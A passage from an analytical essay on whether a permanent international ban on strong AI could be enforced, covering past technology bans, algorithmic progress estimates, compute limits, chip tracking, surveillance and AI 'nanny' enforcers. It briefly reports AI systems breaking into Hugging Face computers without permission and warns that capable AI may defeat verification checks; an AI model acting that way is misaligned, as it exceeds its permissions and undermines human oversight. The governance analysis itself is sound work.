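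The estimates are very rough, and the first depends on geoengineering working as well as its supporters hope. But if they are even close to right, people sometimes pass up enormous benefits without anyone forcing the whole world to agree.

None of the three refusals was complete, though. British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021. Belgium repealed its law on phasing out nuclear power in 2025. In 2022 a tiny American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico as a small attempt at geoengineering, which annoyed the Mexican government. Most of Grace's other examples are also delays or local refusals. They support her argument that people should consider slowing AI down, and she warns against assuming that a delay is worthless if it can't last forever. But a long list of delays is weak evidence that humanity can give up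 a technology for good.

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, looked for cases in which people delayed a technology or held back from it indefinitely. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he describes weapons that governments considered but didn't build, including "death dust" to spread radioactivity and a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also notes that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas has a longlist of about 160 possible cases of restraint, though he says many need much more investigation.

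Some of Maas's cases look doubtful. He includes a 250-year firearms ban by the Tokugawa shoguns, which is close to the story that Enomoto rejects. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a preference for petrol engines as more masculine and better for touring, but weak batteries may explain it just as well. Other cases come from confusion or office politics. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, but nobody could plan to rely on such a mistake.

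### What helped prohibitions to last

The four modern bans differ in ways that help to explain what happened to them:

| Ban | Substitutes | Visibility of violations | Who could break it | Advantage from breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, for a few states | Low | Mostly states, at first | Uncertain |
| CFCs | Good | High, through the air | Thousands of firms | Small savings |
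| Embryo editing | Embryo selection, for most inherited diseases | Low | Many clinics | Small so far |
| Landmines | Partial | High, once someone steps on one | Almost any armed group | Small in peace, larger near a hostile army |

Of the four, the CFC ban has the best record. Good substitutes existed, and outsiders could detect violations. The ban succeeded even though thousands of firms could have broken it, so a ban can work when many are able to build the technology. A ban is easier to police when few can, which probably helped with nuclear weapons, since few groups can enrich uranium without a state behind them. But having few capable builders isn't enough if outsiders can't detect violations. The biological weapons ban, for example, failed to stop one of the few states that most needed watching.

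The landmine withdrawals suggest that a ban is at risk when the advantage of breaking it grows, even if violations are easy to see. Substitutes matter mainly because they keep that advantage small. A foam maker could use another chemical, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can choose an unaffected embryo instead of editing one. But with only four cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can tell how much each condition contributed.

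Strong AI fits this pattern badly in one respect, because the people who want it expect it to give them an overwhelming advantage. Substitutes might reduce the temptation. Aguirre argues in *Close the Gates* that people can get nearly all the benefits they want from AI systems weaker than the ones he would forbid. If so, most people might lose very little under a ban, as with the CFC ban. But weaker systems would not satisfy a government that wanted superintelligence in order to dominate its rivals. Only a few companies now have the hardware and expertise to compete at the frontier, which favours a ban for as long as it remains true.

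Maas is similarly cautious. Governments and companies have found it easier to abandon a technology when it needed many years of work with an uncertain payoff and no profitable intermediate products, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he judged that these features were absent or weaker in AI. Since then the public has become more worried, but several AI companies are competing, and the industry earns tens of billions of dollars a year from intermediate products. An air force can cancel a nuclear-powered bomber that has never flown without taking a service away from customers, but a government that stops AI development has to disappoint investors and customers who are already paying for it.

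### How much can the record prove?

Modern bans on technology are too recent for any country to have kept one for two centuries. The oldest still in force include an 1899 declaration against bullets that expand in the body and the 1925 Geneva Protocol against the use of poison gas and germ weapons.

Even a perfect record of that length would be weak evidence that a ban can last forever. Suppose ten independent bans had each lasted 50 years without a breach, for a combined 500 years. There would still be a 5% chance of that record if each ban had a 0.6% risk of being breached each year. At that rate, a ban has a 55% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.2% chance of lasting a thousand years. Ruling out yearly risks above 0.01% with the same confidence would take a combined 30,000 years or so without a breach.

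The cases are not a random sample, either. People who write about restraint, whether for or against a ban on AI, choose examples that support their case. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is, because histories give more space to wars and new weapons than to machines nobody built. This is plausible, but there is also a bias the other way, because historians can count only the violations that someone discovered. If Pasechnik had not defected, the Biological Weapons Convention would have looked much more successful in 1990 than it was.

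Past bans have been weakest at preventing a first violation. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from its first day. Someone was making CFC-11 illegally within about three years of the worldwide deadline for ending its production. He Jiankui edited human embryos with CRISPR about six years after scientists showed that it could cut chosen stretches of DNA. Yemen laid landmines 12 years after the treaty banning them took effect. None of these four bans would have lasted 15 years if a single violation had been enough to end it.

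People usually, and rightly, count a ban as a success even if a few break it. The Montreal Protocol was a major success although some factories cheated, and the world is much safer because only nine states have nuclear weapons when dozens could have tried to get them. But a ban on strong AI would be breached as soon as anyone built it. Such a ban would need either a cleaner record than any of these bans has had, or a way to reverse a breach much faster than the six or seven years it took with CFC-11.

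## Does strong AI become easier to build under a ban?

Only a few companies can now compete at the frontier of AI. If all of them stopped tomorrow, a ban would start well, but others could become able to build strong AI while it was in force. Cheaper chips let more people afford a given amount of computation. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Published papers, code and models save people from working things out themselves.

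Cheaper chips let more people afford to break a legal limit on computing operations, though the limit stays as strict as before. Better algorithms could let a builder stay below the limit and still produce strong AI.

In the earlier example, a hundred builders each had a one in 10,000 chance of breaching a ban in a given year, which gave the ban a median lifetime of 69 years. If the number of builders grew by 20% a year, the median lifetime would fall to about 15 years. If the number tripled every year, the median lifetime would be less than five years.

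### How fast do algorithms improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. It found that the computation needed to reach a given score had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a factor of nearly 3 a year, much faster than chips improve.

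A later estimate is twice as high. Most tests of AI soon become too easy to be useful, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability. (Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.) They assumed that a model's capability is

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations used to train it, k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the operations needed for the same capability fall by a factor of e^(Δb/k). For leading models Δb was about 0.297 and k averaged 0.168, which gives a factor of about 6.

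The weak point is k, because a small change in it makes a large difference to the answer. If extra computation adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress. The researchers had to estimate k from three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. Using Llama 2 gave a factor of about 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 gave about 20. The full range ran from 1, which would mean no improvement, to 50.

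Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, got much higher figures in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several levels of capability, he took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model, and fitted a trend line to them. The median trend was a 16-fold fall in computation per year. An average weighted by his own judgement of each level gave a 60-fold fall. For the next year he expected a fall of about 20-fold, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

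These studies measure slightly different things. The 2024 paper covers earlier years and only the main phase of training, while Scher includes the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. He also measures catch-up, which is how little computation developers need to repeat what a leading model has already done. Repeating is easier than going first, partly because developers can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique called *distillation*. In an example from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of the computation. Distillation probably doesn't fully explain the high figures, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress. But nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet, so the highest figures better indicate how fast strong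 AI would spread after a breach than how fast the first breach is becoming easier.

Scher's method also relies on few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. At that rate, the computation needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 240 million a year. The Epoch AI article, whose author worked on some of the other estimates, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and gives a guess of about 10 for the yearly factor, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50.

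### From 10^26 operations to 10^24

Suppose that some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, and that the law forbids training runs above 10^24. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach the legal limit after

ln 100 / ln r years.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until the capability fits under the limit |
|---|---|
| 60 times | 1.1 |
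| 16 times | 1.7 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 3 times | 4.2 |
| 1.2 times | 25 |
| 1.02 times | 233 |

The last two rates illustrate a world in which most, or nearly all, research on AI algorithms has stopped. Some improvement might continue through secret work, or because mathematicians and computer scientists discovered something useful while working on other problems. At any of the estimated rates, a ban on large training runs alone would stop preventing this capability within about four years. If research were also effectively banned, the ban on training runs could work for decades or even centuries.

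If the authorities instead kept lowering the limit by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall from 10^24 to 10^20 operations in a little over eight years, and a single H100 chip can perform 10^20 operations in a little over a day. Scher and colleagues point out that if 16 is the right number of H100s to leave unmonitored now, and algorithms keep improving threefold each year, the right number in three years will be less than one. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that meaningful AI development on a laptop may be possible in ten years if research on chips and algorithms continues.

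The draft treaty also forbids research on better AI chips. Such chips would make training cheaper even if algorithms did not improve. Suppose the price of computation halves every two years. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost $1 million in about 13 years. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, the same drop would take just over three years. More efficient chips also use less electricity for the same work, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

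### Would a cap on training slow the research too?

The past rate of algorithmic progress may depend on large training runs, which a ban would stop. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compares older language models with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued up to 10^23, all the improvements studied would together make training more than 20,000 times as efficient. For small runs, better algorithms may have contributed less to progress than better chips.

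Much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions may have come from using a couple of inventions on an ever larger scale. If so, a cap on training runs would end that source of progress, although builders would keep all the gains already available below the cap. The cap would also make new methods harder to discover, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and researchers find out which only by trying them.

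This is encouraging for a ban, but the experiments behind it went no higher than 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and a company could keep improving its training data without any large training runs.

Even if progress slowed on average, it might come in jumps. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to transformers, and most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Long periods of minor refinement separated such changes, so thirty years without a jump would be weak evidence that the next one was not close. Scher and colleagues worry that a sudden invention might give a treaty's members little warning, whereas they could see steady progress coming and adjust their limits.

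### How far behind are the copies?

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these *open-weight* models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, as of October. Public tests may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, which also looked at private tests, found that they do so by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to public tests. But even with a lag of eight months, if a company built strong AI shortly before a ban and the pattern held, people all over the world could be running something similar within a year.

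Once the leading companies stopped, the others could catch up with the last legal closed model, partly by distilling it if it remained in use. They would then have to go further on their own. So we can use the four-month lag to estimate how quickly a ban must reach the followers, but not how quickly they could build something new.

Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, many of them open. Since they can't stop people from using these models, they propose to limit further training of them to 10^23 operations. Even that limit could be hard to enforce, because by their own assumptions about speed, 16 unmonitored H100s would perform 10^23 operations in about ten weeks. By one set of estimates that Epoch AI cites, individual improvements from further training can have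 the same effect as 5 to 30 times as much computation in the original training. A tenfold gain would make an old model trained with 10^25 operations perform like one trained with 10^26, with no large training run for inspectors to notice.

### Can people forget how to build it?

So far the ability to build has only grown, but it can also decay. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that people could lose the ability to make even the atomic bomb. Their argument depends on the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. As Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes them, explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what people can't or don't write down, such as an experienced designer's sense of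 which shortcuts are safe. People mostly pass it on by working together.

The history of the first bomb supports them. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists thought the hard part was producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. But Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

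MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". A later generation would have to reinvent parts of the bomb rather than simply copy it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the idea from individual skills to the whole system of materials, institutions and beliefs that keeps weapons in existence. He argues that people must dismantle this whole system to make disarmament hard to reverse.

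Some of this applies to strong AI. Engineers learn by doing how to run a training job on tens of thousands of chips, and how to judge whether a promising result in a small model will hold in a large one. If nobody did either for forty years, people who had only the published papers would probably make many expensive mistakes. The factor r in the threshold example could even fall below 1 for a while, meaning the capability would become harder to produce each year.

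But papers and code are explicit knowledge, and they would survive as long as people kept copies. A trained model's weights resemble tacit knowledge, because nobody can put into words what the model has learned, yet anyone with the file can copy it exactly. A downloaded model therefore keeps its abilities without anyone having to teach them, as long as someone has the file and a machine that can run it. Current models can also explain research papers and write training code, so they could teach some of the skills that the last generation of engineers had failed to pass on.

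The drafters of a ban would also have to decide how much related work to allow. The draft treaty's exceptions for medium-sized training runs and specialised AI are sensible, and a ban without them would be much less popular. But they would also keep thousands of people in practice at building AI. For a ban to be protected by people forgetting how to build AI, governments would have to stop far more AI research than most of the ban's supporters want to stop.

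### When the builder is an AI system

The supply of skilled people matters less if AI systems can do the research. In 2026 the companies wrote as though AI already helped to develop its successors, and Anthropic probably wouldn't have promised to wait 14 days before using new models in that work if the models couldn't do it. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the models contribute, because they mostly have to rely on the companies, which choose and carry out the measurements themselves and have an interest in impressing investors.

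Chalmers had no conclusive argument that progress would speed up rather than stall once machines were designing better machines. In the usual model of this question, which Epoch AI sets out, doubling the total research effort so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r, where r now stands for the returns to research. If r is above 1, each improvement in the AI researchers leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress stalls. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Many of them assume that efficiency improves threefold a year, so if the true figure is nearer tenfold, r should be higher than they suggest. But they also credit research with gains that came from larger training runs, which is a reason to lower the estimates.

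The author leans towards thinking that a shortage of computation would hold back AIs doing AI research, but still gives roughly a 15% chance to an improvement of five orders of magnitude in a year once AI has automated the research. After an improvement of that size, a capability that had needed 10^29 operations could be built within the treaty's limit. A cap on training runs would presumably make such an improvement less likely, because AIs doing research need large experiments as much as human researchers do.

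A more immediate problem is that if a ban leaves existing models in use, they could be used for the forbidden research. Inspectors can interview the few people with the right skills, but a model with those skills can run in thousands of copies. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new AI than to check that an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. For example, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could allow a data centre to run models but not train them. A model in that data centre could still be used to look for better algorithms, because that only requires running it.

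In 2025, they didn't think existing models were clearly good enough at research for it to matter much, but GPT-6 Astra and its rivals have since made that harder to assume. If governments did have to control how people use existing models, they could restrict companies that run them in their own data centres, but they would have much less influence over somebody who had downloaded one.

In all these cases a person gives the instructions, so the law can still punish a human builder. An AI system that tried to build a successor on its own initiative would need to rent chips, steal them or trick someone into providing them. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI systems can get into computers they have no permission to use, though as far as anyone has reported, they weren't trying to train anything there.

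### Other routes to strong AI

A narrow ban might also miss methods that don't need a large training run in one place. Developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, which adds computation when people use the model but not during training. They can also spread training across many small groups of chips in different places, each too small to attract inspection. The draft treaty restricts research on this kind of distributed training. As for longer reasoning, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on large training runs remaining necessary, and that this may already be changing.

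Other approaches to AI may need far less computation than today's large models. Scher and colleagues list brain-inspired designs, programs that evolve by trial and error, and older AI built from hand-written rules. None of these now rivals the large models. But children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on, so there must be far more efficient ways to learn.

Brain emulation, the route Chalmers relied on, would reproduce the workings of a particular brain in software. The treaty's definition of AI is broad enough to include an emulated person, but its limits on computation apply to training, which it defines as adjusting an AI's parameters by search or learning. A team that copied the connections of a scanned brain might not have trained anything in that sense. The emulation would match a human at most cognitive tasks, so it would be strong AI, and on fast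 enough hardware it could do a year's thinking in a week.

Chalmers allowed three centuries for this. That seems a comfortable margin only if a ban doesn't have to last forever. The treaty's members could ban brain mapping too if it began to look like a route to superintelligence. But by then it might also be helping doctors treat dementia, and a government that wanted to stop it would have to justify that to patients.

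## What would it take to enforce a ban for ever?

How hard it is to enforce a ban on strong AI depends mostly on how much equipment a builder needs. As long as strong AI takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, the authorities can watch a few factories and some very large data centres. If an ordinary computer is ever enough, they would have to watch everyone who owns one. A permanent ban has to allow for this wider surveillance, which a ban of a few decades may never need.

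### While builders need a data centre

Chips are easiest to watch where companies make them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could therefore follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and that governments could halt production as a last resort. A secret factory for such chips isn't feasible today because it would have to be so large and complex.

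Chips already in use are harder to track. Using public sources, Epoch AI located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and traced 15.7 million of the total to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, which might leave about a million unaccounted for. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on spotting secret data centres.

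Inspectors who had to search for buildings would look mainly for cooling equipment. Figures from *How to Catch a GPU* show that this works well for large sites but badly for small ones. The last column assumes that each chip runs at half an H100's peak speed.

| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Power | What is visible from above | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, odd on so small a building | 2 days |
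| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 3 weeks |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |

Somebody with a single container could therefore reach the draft treaty's outright limit on training in about eight months. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in his sample and missed every smaller one. Electricity records don't help much with the smallest sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as the container. But intelligence agencies may be able to do better than one researcher with public images.

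If governments controlled the supply of new chips, they would need to find hidden chips only at the start of a ban. Hidden chips would also wear out. If a tenth of them failed each year, fewer than half would still work after seven years.

### Checking what people do with the chips

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check how the owners use them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this, any of which could in principle work alone. Three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

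With sensors, for example, a company would first declare all the work its chips had done. Inspectors would rerun a sample of that work on computers they trusted and check whether the results matched. Then they would use the power readings to estimate the total work the chips had done. If the declared work accounted for only 80% of that total, the company would have to explain the rest.

None of the three equipment-based methods is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round them until engineers make substantial progress. Governments could start interviews and whistleblower programmes much sooner, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people a secret project needed and how loyal those people were. The analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

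Research is harder to police than large training runs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 methods that might help police it and considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. He cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

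He expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the best ways of finding secret projects, which fits the history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Governments could pay informants and offer them and their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Inspectors would get another chance to catch a secret project if it invented something useful. Its researchers would want to test the invention on more chips, and a ban would put the largest clusters under inspection, so inspectors or their software could spot the unfamiliar method in the code.

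Scher points out that once AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs only chips, so whistleblowers and interviews are little help. Monitoring AI systems would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring researchers. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that highly capable AI systems can't defeat.

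Even perfect inspections would not stop a state that expelled the inspectors and began training openly. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let AI chips keep running under supervision, partly to make the treaty more acceptable. They acknowledge that destroying the chips and closing the factories that make them might force a state that broke the ban to spend a decade or more rebuilding, which would give others much longer to respond. The case for this harsher option is stronger if the ban is meant to be permanent.

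### If an ordinary computer were enough

A good gaming computer might perform 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 in a year. Suppose that producing some dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, and that better methods cut that number to a third every year. In less than ten years, one such computer could produce the capability by running for a year.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what societies would have to do if small groups could cause a catastrophe with equipment that everyone has. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.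 No government could do without metal or collect all the glass, and sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, perhaps only out of curiosity.

His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly how the world works now. States can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law in secret, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake. Among billions of people with different motives, a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

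Bostrom doesn't expect persuasion to reduce the risk from those few by much. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. If every order of magnitude from one to 10,000 is equally likely, halving their number lowers the risk by only about 7.5 percentage points. Similarly, persuading half of the people who want to build strong AI to give up would do little good if any one of the others could build it.

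The two remaining remedies are preventive policing so effective that a state can stop almost anyone before they act, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate. A ban on strong AI would need something like that global governance from the start, because the states now able to build it are tempted to do so. It would also need the policing if individuals could build it.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate preventive policing. Everyone wears around their neck a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI software classifies what they are doing. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the video and can send the police. He estimates that this would cost $140 a person per year, less than 1% of world output. But if the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have about 8,000 false alarms to deal with.

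The tags might also work less well against AI than against bombs, because a training run can continue while its owner sleeps. Governments could instead require every computer to run only approved software. Scher discusses a similar restriction for AI chips and compares it to the digital locks that publishers put on films and music, which have a poor record.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true. He says almost nothing about the disadvantages of surveillance and global governance, because he thinks people already know them, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. He also suggests partial measures that would affect fewer people. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a machine for it. Keeping AI chips in monitored data centres would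 be a similar measure.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that it isn't clear why we must assume that technology will keep developing. The first objection is less reassuring for strong AI than for bombs, because someone might build strong AI in the hope of curing diseases. The second is stronger, because Bostrom's hypothesis applies only if development continues, and a ban on AI research would be an attempt to stop the relevant development. If the ban kept strong AI beyond the reach of ordinary computers, people would not need to wear surveillance tags.

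If the research ban failed, though, governments might have very little time to respond. Somebody could publish a dangerous method overnight, while a surveillance system like the one Bostrom describes would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that building such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to switch it fully on.

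### Would it take a police state?

In *Promise and Peril*, part of his dispute with Joy, Kurzweil argued that abandoning broad areas of technology would drive the work underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" would have the expertise. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he added that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop such technologies, and that even this would probably fail because underground work would continue.

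Kurzweil accepted some restrictions. He wanted nanotechnologists to give up machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and he was willing to allow computer-assisted surveillance by the police. A ban on strong AI would be narrower than Joy's proposal, but it would restrict more than Kurzweil's examples did, because much of the research that leads to strong AI also improves ordinary software.

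Yudkowsky and Soares give nearly the opposite answer in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a ban imposed today need not intrude on the average person's life any more than controls on nuclear weapons technology do, because leading AI systems now require so many special chips and so much electricity. They add that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technologies, and that nuclear treaties did not lead to totalitarianism.

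Kurzweil's view is compatible with Yudkowsky and Soares's because they describe different stages. Kurzweil had in mind technologies that would soon fit in a college laboratory, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act while strong AI still takes a large data centre. A ban could begin with inspections like those for nuclear weapons and end with something like the tags if strong AI became easy enough to build.

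How long the first stage lasts depends on how well the research ban works. Scher informally estimates that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, it would take about 94 to 940 years, instead of less than ten, before a gaming computer could produce the dangerous capability. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it could be far too hopeful if AI systems did research in secret. If it is roughly right, early enforcement could postpone Kurzweil's problem for generations, but a permanent ban would still face it eventually unless progress stopped completely.

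The comparison with nuclear controls also fits ordinary people better than it fits AI researchers. The measures Scher lists include inspectors overseeing monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices without personal phones, lie detectors and sting operations. Nuclear weapons scientists put up with some of this, and American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default. But far more people use the methods behind AI than use bomb designs, so the authorities would have more chances to interfere with harmless work. Scher warns that without proper safeguards, governments could use such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

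### Could an AI keep the ban?

Inspectors retire, and their successors may care less about the ban, so the most durable enforcer might be an AI. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes one that would be roughly as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to surveillance systems worldwide and control a huge force of robots. Its goals would include helping to end disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its work, and it would be strongly inhibited from changing those goals.

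Goertzel thought people could not stop technology without such a system, but he considered a permanent limit undesirable. His nanny would therefore hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that would prevent superintelligence "eternally".

He admitted that installing the nanny would require either the most powerful governments to cooperate far more closely than they do, or one party to act without asking the rest. He also had no perfect way to specify its goals. For example, one goal was to avoid doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose, and another was to prevent threatening technologies. These could conflict if most people wanted superintelligence after fifty years.

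In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain why an institution run by advanced AI could last much longer than one run by people. Human institutions change because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. An AI system is a file, so people or other AI systems can copy it exactly, keep the copies in different places and compare them to find errors. If a new question arose, the institution could restart an early copy and ask how it understood the founders' instructions. They argue that such an institution, if it could also defend itself, could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

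Keeping several copies of a warning can make it much more likely to last. Sebeok's relay of warnings, with a 1% chance of failure at each of a hundred renewals, had only a 37% chance of lasting. Suppose instead that people keep three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of corruption at every renewal, and use the two that agree to correct the third. The chance of getting through all hundred renewals is then about 97%. With five copies, it is 99.9%.

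But copying also preserves any mistakes in the original, and the original would have to be very advanced. Goertzel's nanny would itself breach a permanent ban on strong AI. Even a ban on superintelligence alone would probably forbid it, because its abilities would be so far above a human's.

A nanny would also have to be safe. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an argument by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that this would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of creating a reliably friendly superintelligence. If people could build an AI they could trust to guard them for ever, one of the main reasons for the ban would no longer apply. They might still worry about unemployment or the concentration of power, but a nanny in control of the world's robots would hardly reduce those worries.

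*First human upload as AI Nanny* proposes a human mind copied into software as a candidate for the simplest and safest system that could enforce the ban. This upload would be less alien than Goertzel's machine but would still count as strong AI.

Narrower AI tools could help enforce the ban without breaching it. Clymer's program already recognises large data centres, and Scher suggests that AI could review the code of research organisations and report only possible violations. This reviewer would need to spot new training methods and resist attempts to trick it. It might need to understand AI research well enough to do some itself, though checking an idea is usually easier than coming up with one.

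Governments could preserve a tool like this exactly, as Finnveden and his colleagues imagine for more advanced systems. But it would get worse at recognising new methods unless people updated it, and the same people could switch it off. A weak system could help inspectors do their jobs better, but it couldn't keep the ban going after people stopped wanting it, because that would require an enforcer able to overpower them.

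### Who would restrain the enforcers?

An enforcer that nobody can overpower could do a great deal of harm. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks what it would take for a totalitarian government to last. Nazi Germany fell because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less oppressive after Stalin and Mao died and less fanatical leaders took over. Both could also be compared with freer and richer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no other countries to fight or be compared with, and new technology could help it detect dissent and choose loyal successors.

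Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within the next thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. If the number of independent countries didn't fall, he put the chance at 0.1%, and if it fell to one, at 25%. These guesses show how much he thinks depends on whether some places remain beyond a regime's reach. A permanent ban on strong AI would need enforcers who could reach everywhere to enforce it.

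Bostrom shares some of this fear. He writes that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. The institutions that Finnveden and his colleagues describe would make this danger worse, because they could preserve a dictator's wishes as faithfully as a ban on strong AI.

Scher and colleagues reply that the race to build superintelligence is the greater danger to freedom. They think that if a company built one that obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. That is a good reason to accept some extra state power in the next few decades, but a weaker reason to accept it for ever, because the risk that somebody takes control of the enforcers accumulates over time, as does the risk that somebody breaches the ban.

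Suppose stronger enforcement cuts the yearly risk of a breach from 1% to 0.1%, but adds a 0.2% yearly risk that somebody captures the enforcers. If weaker enforcement carries no risk of capture, stronger enforcement raises the chance of getting through a century without a breach or a capture from 37% to 74%. But if the risk of capture is 1% a year, that chance is 33%, slightly worse than under weaker enforcement. Over a thousand years, even with the 0.2% capture risk, the chance of avoiding both is only about 5%.

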